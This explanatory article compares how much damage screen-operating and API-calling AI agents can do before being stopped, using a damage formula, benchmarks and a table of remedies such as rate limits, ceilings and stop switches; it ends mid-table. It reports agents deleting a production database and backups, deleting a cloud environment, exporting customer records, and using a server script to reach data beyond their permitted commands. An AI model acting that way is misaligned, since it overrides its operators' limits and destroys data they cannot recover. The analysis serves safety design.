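# How much damage AI agents can do before they are stopped: operating screens versus calling APIs

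## How an agent's speed turns a mistake into damage

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as booking a meeting, correcting a customer record or restarting a server, and carries them out in other software on someone's behalf. A *screen agent* reads the graphical interface that a person would use and acts by clicking, typing and scrolling. An *API agent* sends structured commands, either through a web API (application programming interface, the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs) or through a command line, where the computer acts on typed text. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a calendar. The API agent creates a one-hour meeting with a single call, while the screen agent opens the calendar's web page, finds the date, fills in the fields and presses the button.

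Agents sometimes misread an ordinary request or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or an email. An agent whose actions or access rights an attacker has taken over is a *hijacked agent*. In either case, the agent keeps acting until something stops it, and the most it can damage before then is its *blast radius*. Screen agents work slowly and usually handle one item at a time, while commands can change or delete thousands of items within seconds. Whether screen agents are safer also depends on several quantities besides speed.

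### What happens in one cycle

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes how a screen agent works. The developer's application sends the model a task. The model returns a request, typically for a screenshot, and the application takes one and sends it back. The model then returns a request for a left click at a particular pixel, such as 512 across and 742 down. The application performs the click and sends back a new screenshot. This cycle repeats until the model returns plain text with no further request. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same loop for that company's models.

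Some screen agents take several actions between screenshots, without seeing what each one did. Anthropic's tool accepts a click, some typing and a final screenshot in one reply, and the agent in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) could issue up to 16 inputs before it saw the screen again. Because one reply can complete a whole multistep action, Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential steps to put the check before each input.

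An API agent doesn't need a picture of the screen. Its instructions include a list of the available commands and the arguments each one takes. In what Anthropic calls a round trip, the model names a command and fills in the arguments (delete record, number 4417), the application runs it and returns a structured reply (deleted, or an error code), and the model continues.

The two kinds of agent are now closer in competence than they used to be. Aggarwal and Welleck gave the same Gemini models the same tasks through a screen and through text commands, in four competitions on navigation and image segmentation. The scores were within four points of each other, and the models scored higher through the screen in two of the four competitions. These tasks are unusual and quite different from office work, and the comparison measured success but not time.

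### Three speeds of API work

API agents work at three very different speeds. In the slowest kind, the model chooses every call. It reads the last reply, picks the next command and waits for the result, so the agent can go no faster than the model can produce answers. It is still usually faster than a screen agent, since one call replaces several clicks, but it does not process thousands of items in a second.

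A model can write a short script that calls a service in a loop, without returning to the model between calls. In an example from Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, checking 20 employees' expenses against their budgets ordinarily takes 20 round trips through the model, whereas a single script runs all 20 lookups and returns only the employees who overspent. If a service replies in 20 milliseconds, a loop that waits for each reply makes 50 calls a second, and 20 such loops running in parallel make 1,000. Keeping the intermediate results out of the model saves time and money, but it also means the model cannot detect an error at the third record unless the script tests for it.

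A *batch call* is one command that changes, reads or deletes many items at once. In SQL, the usual language of databases, `DELETE FROM customers` with no condition attached deletes every record in the customers table. The agent only sends the command, and the database then deletes the records as fast as its hardware allows. In 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 695 reported failures of AI systems.

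Only scripts and batch calls reach hundreds or thousands of items per second, but agents that operate screens can sometimes use them or something equivalent. In most mail programs, clicking "select all" and then "delete" has the same effect as a batch call. Anthropic does not allow scripts to call its screen tools, but OpenAI recommends that developers let its GPT-6 Astra model operate screens through code, where one call can combine clicks with loops. The link between screens and slowness therefore depends on how most agents work at present.

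### The damage formula

The quantities that matter fit into one line:

**items lost = (1 − u) × min(S, b × r × (Tn + Ts))**

Here *r* is the action rate, the number of actions the agent completes per unit of time, and *b* is the number of items each action affects. *Tn* is the time to notice, which runs from the first harmful action until a person or a monitor detects that something is wrong. *Ts* is the time to stop, which runs from that moment until the harmful actions end. *S* is the number of items within the agent's reach, and *u* is the share of the damage someone can later reverse. The "min" caps the damage at *S* because an agent cannot ruin more items than it can reach.

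The formula assumes that every action is harmful. If only some are, *r* should count only those. Time is measured from the first harmful action, so at least one has always happened by the time the agent is stopped. If that action is a batch call that covers everything, it does all the damage, and reacting faster doesn't reduce it.

Engineers who keep large websites running have long reasoned this way about outages. In *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles*, Google engineer Taylor (2019) plots how users' happiness falls during an outage. The fall is smaller if the team detects the fault sooner, mitigates it sooner, or makes the slope less steep. These correspond to *Tn*, *Ts* and the product *b × r*. The standard measure of time to detect, given in O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, starts when the impact begins, not at the first complaint.

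A hypothetical firm has 10,000 customer records and an agent that has misunderstood how to update them. The agent spoils one record every three minutes if it operates a screen, 50 a second if it runs a script, and all 10,000 at once if it makes a single batch call. No records have been restored yet, so *u* is zero.

| Time until the agent stops | Screen agent | Script | Batch call |
|---|---|---|---|
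| 1 minute | 1 at most | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 hour | 20 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 day | 480 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 weeks | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The script finishes after 200 seconds. The screen agent needs 500 hours, or a little under 21 days, so it finishes too if nobody looks for about three weeks. Each figure is *S* divided by *b × r*, and it is the time people have to notice and stop the agent if they are to save anything. A slower agent gives people more time but does not ensure that anyone uses it.

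The formula counts all items equally, but one wrong payment can do more harm than thousands of misspelt addresses. Wang and colleagues describe how Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours through a single decision to delete and recreate a computing environment while fixing a bug. They also describe a financial firm's agent that exported 45,000 customer records after a request phrased as routine administration. The firm still had its data, but nobody can make a recipient forget what was leaked, so *u* is close to zero here. Comparing such incidents would require weighting each item by the harm its loss does, and those weights are usually guesses.

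### Whether slowness gives people time

One view is that someone will notice a screen agent's mistake before it does much damage, because the agent works slowly and in view. Zhang and colleagues point out that a user can watch each click and typed word as it happens, and can intervene or adjust. API calls run behind the scenes, and the user often sees only the outcome. The table supports this view if someone checks within the hour, with 20 records lost by the screen agent and 10,000 by the API agent.

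The other view is that the slowness was never designed as a safeguard. A screen agent takes three minutes per record because of how long a model takes to study a picture, and that time will shrink as models get faster. The pace also limits only a single agent. A hundred screen agents on a hundred virtual machines spoil 2,000 records an hour between them and finish the firm's 10,000 in five hours. People may also be unable to see the agent working. In Anthropic's guide, the agent works on a virtual display inside a sealed-off computing environment, so nobody sees it on a screen unless the developer provides one.

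Slow damage can also be harder to notice. Suppose the firm has an alarm that goes off once 1 percent of its records fail a check. The script sets it off after two seconds and the screen agent after five hours, each having spoiled 100 records. If the staff then need one minute to cut off access, the script spoils another 3,000 records and the screen agent at most one. With this type of alarm, slowness reduces the damage done during *Ts* but not during *Tn*. The reduction is large here, but it depends on the firm having an alarm.

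People are less reliable than alarms at noticing problems. Wang and colleagues describe a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks while customers talked it into discounts and free goods, until the business went broke. The problem was visible in the accumulated results but not in any single exchange. They also cite a fatal crash in which a Tesla driver, who had used Autopilot regularly for months, had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes, despite repeated warnings. Someone supervising a slow and mostly correct agent has the same reasons to look away, and *Tn* may grow with every uneventful day.

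A slow agent can also reduce *u*. If the firm keeps its backups for 14 days and doesn't discover the problem until the screen agent has spoiled the last record, the oldest backup already contains nearly 3,300 spoiled records. The firm could undo almost all of the script's damage if it found it the next morning.

Reach also adds to the damage screen agents can do. Application programmers decide which commands an API offers, and they can set permissions or limits for each one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that screen agents can reach old and proprietary programs that have no usable API, and Zhang and colleagues warn that these agents may stumble on privileged or destructive controls that the task doesn't require. So a screen agent may have a low *r* and a high *S*.

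The first view's arithmetic is right wherever a competent observer is present, but the second view is right that a screen doesn't provide one. Incident reports can't be used to measure how often each situation occurs. Wang and colleagues found 152 cases in which an error went unnoticed until it had affected something else, 60 in which people had no time to act, 42 in which an attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed, and 42 with no effective repair. These categories correspond well, in order, to *Tn*, the race between *b × r* and the human response, *Ts*, and *u*. But the collection includes many chatbots that took no action in other software, and the counts reflect what journalists and databases recorded.

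### Which remedy changes which term

If slowness is useful because it gives people time to stop an agent, designers can deliberately build that time into an API. They can also work on the other factors that determine the damage.

| Remedy | What it does | Term it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Refuses or delays requests beyond a cap within a short period | *r* |
| Quota | Grants a user or project a fixed allowance of use over a stated period, often in weighted units | the average of *r*, or of *b × r* if the units reflect items |
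| Cap on batch size | Rejects commands that touch too many items | *b* |
| Narrower permissions | Put data and commands out of the agent's reach | *S* |
| Ceiling | Halts the agent when its total reaches a cap, until someone renews the allowance | puts a smaller number in place of *S* |
| Monitoring | Raises an alarm | *Tn* |
| Stop switch | Cuts off the agent's access | *Ts* |
| Delayed deletion | Keeps deleted data recoverable for a set time before destroying it | *u* |

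A rate limit comes closest to reproducing the slowness of a screen. Limited to one record per second, the invented script would need two hours and 47 minutes to process the 10,000 records, instead of 200 seconds. Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a page in a widely used list of security risks, lists rate limits among the measures that do not prevent it but can limit the damage. Fewer bad actions in a given period leave more opportunity for monitoring to find them before the harm is serious, so a rate limit depends on *Tn* just as a slow screen does. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

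A rate limit's effect also depends on what it counts. Anthropic counts each call a script makes towards its rate limits individually, even when the calls run in a loop. But a limit on requests doesn't stop a single request from deleting 10,000 records. To prevent that, the service has to count items instead of requests, or cap *b*.

A ceiling limits damage even when nobody is watching. With a ceiling of 100 records, the script and the screen agent each spoil 100 and halt, whether staff check after a minute or a month. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for military AI agents, instead gives each command a score from 0, for fully reversible actions such as reading a database, to 1, for actions such as transmitting authority to release a weapon. When an agent's total score reaches its "irreversibility budget", it must pause until a person authorises it again. This accounts for some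 commands being more harmful than others, which a plain count does not, but only if somebody has scored the commands correctly.

Delayed deletion and other forms of undo work after the agent has acted, and how much they restore depends on the type of action. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) proposes a safety score for the actions of agents that repair servers. The score is one minus the product of the action's blast radius, as a fraction of the largest among the candidate actions, and the share that cannot be undone. Actions that score at least 0.6 run automatically, and the rest go to a person. The paper sets reversibility at 0.90 for rolling back a configuration and 0.10 for a restart, so even with the largest blast radius a rollback would run automatically, while a restart would need a person's review. The figures are based on only 30 hand-labelled recoveries. *Parallax*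 (2026) has the system take a snapshot before every destructive action, but acknowledges that this cannot recall a sent email or a published message.

Human approval before each action would prevent more harm than any of these, but it would reduce *r* to the reviewer's pace. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that for work at machine speed, an accountable person should set bounds in advance, within which the system may do without asking only what the organisation can reverse in a tolerable time. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend several nested limits, from a sandbox (an isolated space for running programs) out to rate limits and budget caps. They add that tighter containment also reduces what the agent can do. For example, if the invented firm wanted its agent to correct all 10,000 records under a ceiling of 100, the agent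 would need 99 renewals. Huang and Zhou observe that people who face too many approval prompts begin to click "approve" by reflex.

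## One admin panel worked through its screen and through its API

Reflex's 2026 benchmark, *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*, compares how long a screen agent and an API agent took to do the same job in the same application. The application is an admin panel, an internal website where a shop's staff manage 900 customers, 600 orders and 324 reviews. The agent has to find the customer named Smith with the most orders, accept all of that customer's pending reviews, and mark the latest open order as delivered. According to the public code repository, Reflex's *Browser agent vs API agent benchmark*, the correct result is four accepted reviews and one delivered order, so the job takes five writes (changes to stored data).

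Reflex has a commercial interest in the outcome. It makes a framework for building web applications in Python. Its enterprise package includes a plugin that generates an API from an application's *event handlers*, the functions that run when someone clicks a button or fills in a field. The API agent in the benchmark used this plugin. The company has published the code, data and individual run results, so anyone can repeat the test.

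Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The screen agent operated a browser through a tool called browser-use. The API agent had a few commands that Reflex's staff had written by hand on top of the generated API, such as one to list customers and one to update an order.

At first both agents received the same six-sentence description of the task. The API agent completed it, but the screen agent accepted one of the four reviews and moved on without scrolling down to the other three. Reflex then rewrote the screen agent's instructions as a 14-step walkthrough that named the menus, tabs and fields to use, and the agent succeeded in all three runs. The two agents in the final comparison therefore differed in their instructions as well as their interfaces, although the extra help went to the screen agent, which was the slower one.

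| | Screen agent, Sonnet 4 | API agent, Sonnet 4 | API agent, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Steps or calls | 53 ± 13 | 8 | 8 |
| Time in seconds | 1,003 ± 254 | 19.7 ± 2.8 | 7.7 ± 0.5 |
| Input tokens (units of text or image the model reads) | 550,976 | 12,151 | 9,478 |
| Writes per minute | 0.3 | 15 | 39 |

The figures are averages, with standard deviations after the ± sign, and the last row is the five writes divided by the average time. With the same model, the screen agent took 51 times as long as the API agent. It needed 6.6 times as many steps, and each step took about 19 seconds instead of 2.5, partly because the model had to process a new screenshot of the page.

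The screen agent's times ranged from 853 to 1,296 seconds, and three runs are too few to give a reliable average. But even its fastest run took 43 times as long as the average API run, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The larger weakness is that Reflex tested only one task in one application. Haiku, a smaller and faster Claude model, failed both of its attempts through the browser, one with screenshots and one without.

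### An hour of wrong changes to 900 customers

Suppose each agent has misunderstood its instructions and is making a wrong change to every customer record, and nobody notices for an hour. At the speeds measured in the benchmark, the screen agent spoils 18 of the 900 records, or 2 percent, and would need 50 hours to spoil them all. The API agent spoils all 900 in 59 minutes, or in 23 minutes with Haiku.

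These rates include the time the agents spent searching for the right customer, order and reviews. An agent working down a list searches less, so both would probably go faster. If the screen agent needed only two steps per record, at 19 seconds each, it would spoil about 95 records in the hour. The API agent, with one call per record, would finish after 37 minutes. It would then be about 15 times as fast as the screen agent instead of 51, but in an hour the screen agent would still spoil only a tenth of the firm's records, while the API agent would spoil them all.

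The API agent in this test was also working at the slowest of the three speeds of API work, without scripts or batch calls.

### 440 desktop tasks with a much smaller gap

A larger comparison did not find a difference anywhere near 51-fold. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, including the audio editor Audacity, the diagram program draw.io and the LibreOffice spreadsheet. The screen agents and the command-line agents had the same goals and starting files, and their final results had to pass the same automatic checks. Three models used both interfaces.

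| Model | Average time by screen | Average time by command line | Ratio | Tasks passed by screen | Tasks passed by command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 456 s | 254 s | 1.8 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 346 s | 249 s | 1.4 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 245 s | 209 s | 1.2 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested only on the command line, averaged 188 seconds and passed 48.2 percent. The leading models took 245 to 456 seconds by screen and 188 to 254 seconds by command line. Two other models, Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi-K2.6, took more than 20 minutes per task by screen.

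The low pass rates on the command line complicate the comparison. When average time is divided by pass rate, the screen was faster for GPT-5.4 and both Claude models. GPT-5.4 spent 771 seconds per completed task by screen and 1,047 by command line. Success matters as well as speed because an agent that competently carries out a wrong instruction does more damage than one that fails halfway.

Most of the difference from Reflex's result probably comes from the type of task and the rules. The tasks are mostly single edits or short series of edits. One is to create and name three audio tracks, another is to change a sound-quality setting, and the larger examples in the paper are to draw a diagram with about a dozen shapes. A model chooses the commands as it goes, and with so few items, being able to issue them quickly helps little.

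Zhou and colleagues also barred the command-line agents from free scripting. The agents had to make every change through CLI-Anything, a collection of ready-made commands for each application, or through commands that its instructions recommended. They could use the command line to find and run these commands and to inspect files, but they couldn't write a Python script that edited a file directly. If the collection offered no way to do a task, the agent had to declare it infeasible. These rules suit the researchers' aim of comparing interfaces rather than programming skill, but they also rule out the scripts an API agent could use to change hundreds of items in seconds.

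The screen agents sometimes ran out of steps on tasks with more items. One task was to draw a four-page diagram of a software system, with named pages, labelled shapes and connecting lines. All the command-line agents completed it, but the screen agents reached their step limit with only part of the diagram drawn.

### How the gap grows

Part of the time a job takes is roughly fixed, because the agent has to work out how the software behaves and check the result. The rest grows with the number of items, so the fixed part dominates on small jobs. Zhou and colleagues found evidence of this fixed part with both commands and screens. When they repaired gaps in the command collection, GPT-5.5's average time fell from 188 to 163 seconds, which they attribute to less exploration. When they gave GPT-5.4 step-by-step directions for 176 of the screen tasks, its time fell by a fifth, but its pass rate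 barely changed.

A rough calculation for larger jobs assumes 180 seconds of fixed work for every agent. The screen agent then spends 38 seconds on each record and the API agent 2.5 seconds, as in the two-step example above. A script spends 0.02 seconds waiting for each reply.

| Records to change | Screen agent | API agent, one call per record | API agent, script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
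| 10 | 9.3 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 900 | 9 hours 33 minutes | 40.5 minutes | 3.3 minutes |

For one record, the screen agent takes 1.2 times as long as either alternative, which is close to the smallest ratio in the 440-task study. For 900 records, it takes 14 times as long as the agent that makes separate calls and 174 times as long as the script. The assumptions are crude, but regardless of the exact figures, the gap grows with the number of records, and it grows much more if the API agent is free to write a script.

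Most of the fixed work also happens before the agent changes anything, but the damage formula covers only the period from the first harmful action onward. The average time per task therefore understates how much faster an API agent does damage once it has begun.

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow make the same point about scripts in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026). They ran 729 tasks on three business platforms. One of their agents had a terminal, where it could write and run code. Another could send any request to the platform's API, but only one at a time. The two had almost equal success rates, and the agent without a terminal was cheaper. The researchers expect the terminal agent to be faster and cheaper on bulk changes, because it can run a loop, but they didn't measure the difference, and few of the tasks involved such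 changes.

An audit of the requests that changed data found that unintended writes were rare for both browser and terminal agents. This is some evidence that the choice of interface affects the pace of mistakes more than their frequency. However, the audit covered only the agents' requests, not the state in which they left the platform, and no task included an attacker.

### Whether an API is easier to restrict

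The comparison depends on how well an owner can limit what an agent does, as well as on the agent's speed. Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft argue that APIs have an advantage here because each endpoint (an address at which a service accepts one type of request) can have its own authentication, access rules and rate limit. A graphical interface has no equivalent set of control points, because its designers expected a person with a mouse. They therefore recommend API agents where controlled access matters, because these agents can perform only a predefined set of operations.

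According to Reflex's documentation, *Event Handler API Plugin*, a developer using the API that Reflex generates can give any event handler its own rate limit, require a particular permission for it, or block it for API callers while leaving it available in the browser. The API also has a general limit of 60 calls a minute. These rate limits don't apply to actions in the browser, so they would not slow a screen agent that became as fast as an API agent.

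The default settings would have done little to slow the benchmark's API agent, though. Its eight calls became about 14 requests to the server, or 43 a minute, which is below the limit. On a long job, Haiku would exceed the limit, and the time it needs to spoil 900 records would rise from 23 minutes to 42. The limit would slow a script most. If each change took one request, 900 changes would take 15 minutes instead of 18 seconds.

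The limit also applies to each access token, the credential that identifies a session, and one network address can obtain 10 new anonymous tokens a minute. Each new token brings a new allowance, although in an application with user accounts these tokens work only for functions that the developer has opened to anonymous visitors. The limit does not restrain batch calls either. The documentation's example support-ticket tracker has a function that clears the whole board in one request.

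An API doesn't come with such controls automatically. Reflex first released the plugin on April 24, 2026, and added the rate limits on August 14, according to the enterprise package's changelog (Reflex, 2026). Until the August release, a caller could take over someone else's session by knowing or guessing its identifier.

The idea that an API offers a small, predefined set of operations fits these products less well. Every event handler that the application's developers write becomes available through the API unless they restrict it. Reflex's second post about the benchmark, *500,000 Tokens to Click a Dropdown*, presents this as a selling point, because an agent can then call every action a person can take in the browser. Such an agent can take the same actions as a screen agent, at a much higher rate. Bechard and colleagues similarly advise software companies to make everything users can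 do on screen possible through the API.

A firm that narrows an agent's commands gives up some useful work. Agents limited to ready-made sets of commands completed between 33 and 39 percent of the ServiceNow researchers' tasks, depending on the model, while terminal agents completed between 73 and 79 percent. Many of the failures occurred because no suitable command existed. Zhou and colleagues likewise traced 94 percent of a sample of command-line failures to missing or faulty commands.

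Restricting an agent's commands sometimes does prevent damage. The command set for ERPNext, a business-management platform, let agents create, read and update records but not delete them, so they could not do the benchmark's ten deletion tasks. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, however, an agent with a restricted command set created a script on the server and ran it to reach data that none of its commands exposed. Bechard and colleagues conclude that restrictions belong in the permissions of the agent's account, with read-only access for work that only retrieves information, and in a separate checkpoint that holds the password and can refuse the agent's requests. These measures limit an agent even if it writes its own commands, but they all depend on someone setting narrow enough permissions beforehand.

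## Why screen agents are slow, and how quickly they are getting faster

Screen agents spend most of their time waiting for a model to answer. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) recorded every stage of an agent's work on 37 desktop tasks, a tenth of the widely used OSWorld test collection. In one of its examples, an agent takes 12 minutes to double the line spacing of two paragraphs, which a typical computer user does in under 30 seconds.

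Abhyankar and colleagues timed Agent S2, which adds stages to the usual cycle of screenshot and click. A large model (here GPT-4.1) plans each action, and a smaller model finds the coordinates of the button or field. After the click, the large model checks the new screenshot to judge whether the action worked, a stage called reflection. Planning and reflection took 75 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the application. In slides for a 2026 conference, the researchers put a typical step at 20 to 30 seconds.

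Steps late in a task can take three times as long as early ones, because each request to the model contains the history of all previous steps. The 2025 paper reports that the leading agents also take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary, and the published 2026 version of *OSWorld-Human* raises this range to 2.7 to 4.3. In tasks that failed after 50 or more steps, two thirds of the steps repeated something that hadn't worked.

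### How fast an agent could be without the thinking

In tasks that involved several applications, Agent S2 spent 1.2 percent of its time on screenshots and 1.9 percent on clicking and typing. If everything else took no time, it would be about 32 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.031). The recorded stages add up to only 98 percent of the time, so this limit is nearer 20 if the missing time was also spent on screenshots and actions. An extended draft of *OSWorld-Human* adds a second agent, GTA1, which requests four plans at every step and uses a model to choose one. GTA1 spent 1.1 percent of its time on screenshots and actions, so its limit is above 90.

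These multiples are large because the two agents' models take so long to respond. *PastForward* (2026) reports that an agent on a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra phone took an average of 11.1 seconds per step. The model took 8.6 of those seconds, and the agent spent the other 2.5 waiting for the app to show its next screen. *Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling* (Winston, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes 73 percent of a browser agent's time to the model.

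| Agent | Share of time outside the models | Speed-up if the models took no time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent S2, tasks across desktop applications | 3% | 32 times |
| Phone agent | 23% | 4.4 times |
| Browser agent | 27% | 3.7 times |

The model accounts for most of the delay in all three cases, but the thirtyfold figure does not apply generally. Part of the remaining time comes from pauses that programmers choose to add. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports that a click in one test environment takes 2.8 seconds, of which 2.1 are fixed pauses. The click request takes 0.15 seconds and capturing and transferring the next screenshot takes 0.5, so the whole step would take about 0.7 seconds without the pauses. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) inserts three seconds after each action. Such pauses give the software time to respond, but an agent could instead watch for the change and continue as soon as it appears.

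### Four ways to remove the thinking time

Winston and colleagues, at Stanford, have the model write a program for the whole task before anything runs. They call this method "agent JIT compilation", after the just-in-time compilers that translate code into a faster form as a program runs. During a setup of 25 to 90 minutes per application, a model turns recordings of earlier work into reusable tools, such as one for listing restaurants and one for adding an item to a basket. Each tool comes with a statement of what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. When a task arrives, the model writes several candidate programs in parallel. A checker rejects those that would use a tool in the wrong place, estimates how long the rest would take, and picks the fastest. The chosen program still operates the website's pages, but it calls the model only for judgements that ordinary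 code can't make, such as which product fits a vague request.

On 37 tasks in five web applications, the average time fell from 122.1 seconds with Browser-Use, the tool that Reflex also tested, to 11.7 seconds, and accuracy rose by 28 percentage points. The tenfold speedup exceeds the limit of 3.7 in the table, so the programs must have saved time in the browser as well. On tasks with five or more items, the time fell from 169 to 14.3 seconds. A program can loop over a list, which gives a screen agent the main advantage of an API agent's script. The checks before and after each tool can detect that the agent is on the wrong page, but not that it has misunderstood what the user wanted.

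The method requires setup, so it suits applications that an agent uses repeatedly. A redesigned page can break the tools. Bot detectors, rate limits and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out) can make the checks fail, and the agent then falls back on slow, general-purpose clicking. All the test sites were sandboxed copies without real users.

*Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach and prepares decisions before they are needed. While waiting for something to happen on the screen, the model writes a *policy tree*, a short list of possible events with a sign to look for, an action and a deadline for each. When the screen changes, the same model gives only a very short answer naming the matching event, and the program carries out the prepared action. If nothing matches, the agent stops and plans again.

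The researchers tested this on a page that briefly displayed a request to press one of three keys. When the request stayed up for 650 milliseconds, an ordinary agent pressed the right key in time in 21 of 42 trials and the prepared agent in 33. Neither pressed a wrong key, although wrong presses occurred in other trials where the researchers had allowed too few branches. The prepared agent generated 3.2 times as many tokens as the ordinary one. On 39 tasks from an outside benchmark, it did no better than the ordinary agent (six successes against seven), because the method works only if someone can list the possible responses in advance. The gain appeared with only two of six models, both from the same family.

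Policy trees help an agent react faster to an event but don't reduce its total thinking, so they wouldn't help it get through a long list of records. They matter more for the examples Dong and colleagues give, such as dialogs that close by themselves and short-lived login requests. If an agent answers a warning in a third of a second, a person watching has no time to object.

The model can also be much smaller. *GUI-JEPA* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a phone agent that chooses actions without generating text. It gets the list of buttons and fields from the phone's accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen that screen readers also use. It converts the screenshot into numbers once, scores every possible action against the instruction, and picks the one with the highest score. The median step took between 51.5 and 74 milliseconds, depending on numerical precision.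 On the same hardware, a conventional model with 17 times as many parameters took 207 milliseconds.

GUI-JEPA chose the correct action in 61 percent of steps when it knew only the overall goal, while the larger model did so in 71 percent. If errors were independent, GUI-JEPA would complete a five-step task about 8 percent of the time. The researchers tested it on single recorded steps and supplied the correct history each time, so it has not had to recover from its own mistakes. Their timings also exclude capturing the screen and retrieving the accessibility tree. On Abhyankar and colleagues' desktop system, producing that tree took 3 to 26 seconds. Phones may be much quicker, but a delay anywhere near this long would cancel the gain in speed.

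The larger model also read a screenshot and wrote out its action, in 207 milliseconds, but the action was only about 12 tokens long. So agents that take 20 seconds per step are slow because they use larger models, read longer histories and write far more text before they act, not merely because they read screenshots.

*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) reports a similar result with Chronotope, a controller that monitors the screen while the model is choosing an action. When the model proposes an action, the controller checks it against the newest screenshot. It keeps the action if nothing relevant has changed, updates it if only the position or the text to type is out of date, and calls the model again if the action itself no longer makes sense. In one test, the agent had to click a balloon drifting at four pixels per second. The original click always missed, and calling the model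 again also produced a miss every time, because the balloon kept moving while the model ran. Updating the coordinates succeeded in all 100 trials.

With the same 27-billion-parameter model, Chronotope's median time from a change on the screen to the resulting action was 85.5 percent lower than that of Agent S3, the successor to Agent S2. Of those 85.5 percentage points, 61.4 came from having the model write less, 16.2 from a faster way to find the target and 7.1 from shorter inputs. Agent S3 is wordy, so the same changes would save less time with less wordy agents. Updating pending actions contributed little to the reduction and relied on rules written for each task. The five main tasks were artificial. On a broader benchmark, Chronotope took about 1.6 seconds per action and completed at most 49 of 100 tasks.

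### How fast current agents are

Measured step times vary widely. The rows differ in hardware and in what counts as a step, so only the large differences in time mean much.

| Agent | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| Agent S3, desktop (model time only) | 27 |
| Desktop agents timed by Abhyankar and colleagues | 20–30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in a browser, from Reflex's test | 19 |
| Phone agent timed in *PastForward* | 11 |
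| Phone agents with about 8 billion parameters, live apps | 2.6–10.6 |
| Chronotope | 1.6 |

Stagehand (2026), a ranking of models on browser tasks, covers newer commercial models but reports seconds per task instead of per action. In its June 2026 figures, newer versions were not consistently faster. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 161 seconds, down from 215 for Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.8 took 185 seconds, up from 116 for Opus 4.7. Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate model, at 91 percent, but at 530 seconds it was the slowest of those at the top of the list. Gemini 3 Flash took 113 seconds and was 72 percent accurate.

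One explanation is that developers give up some speed so that agents can reason for longer, which makes them more accurate. The length of reasoning is often adjustable, and *OSWorld 2.0* tested GPT-5.5 at four reasoning levels and the Claude Opus models at five. A firm used to a slow screen agent could find it much faster after someone lowers the reasoning level or switches to a smaller model.

### Speed without a faster model

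Firms can also run many screen agents at once. In the earlier example of wrong changes to 900 customers, the screen agent needed two 19-second steps per record. Sixteen such agents in separate browser sessions would match the speed of one API agent that makes a separate call for each record. Matching a script that waits 0.02 seconds per reply would take 1,900 screen agents. Sixteen agents would finish sooner than one but cost roughly the same per record, because the number of steps doesn't change.

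Splitting work between parallel workers speeds up long lists of independent items, such as reading the first three reviews of each vendor or changing 900 customer records, but it doesn't speed up every task. When Winston and colleagues split small web tasks this way, the average time rose from 157 to 166 seconds with GPT-4.1 and from 130 to 149 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the tasks were so short that dividing them took more time than it saved.

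Mixed agents call tools where possible and otherwise click on the screen. *Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to make screen agents cheaper and faster, identifies switching between the screen and other ways of acting as a recurring idea in recent research. Some agents make their own tools by turning a procedure they have worked out on a website into a reusable command. Websites can also supply tools. In nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026), which covers 49 tasks on eight sites, agents using tools that the sites provided were three to four times as fast as agents that read screenshots or the page's structure. The agents using site tools succeeded in 97 percent of attempts, compared with 84 to 94 percent for the others.

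The average gain is smaller when the model still runs between calls. Winston and colleagues gave Browser-Use the same ready-made tools as their compiled programs, and its time fell only from 122 to 80 seconds. But an agent that uses both screens and APIs may spend ten minutes clicking through menus and then change every record with one batch call. Someone who has only watched it click has not seen how fast it can make changes.

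### Whether pages and sites will keep the pace down

Screen work will probably remain slower than API work because pages take time to load, tasks take many steps in interfaces built for people, and websites restrict automated visitors. These three obstacles differ in how much they protect against damage.

Loading time limits how fast a screen agent can work, however much the model improves. The next table shows how long one would need to spoil 900 records at two steps each. The lower rows assume that the model takes no time, so they show minimum times, not forecasts.

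| Time per step | One session | Ten sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 19 seconds (Reflex's browser agent) | 9.5 hours | 57 minutes |
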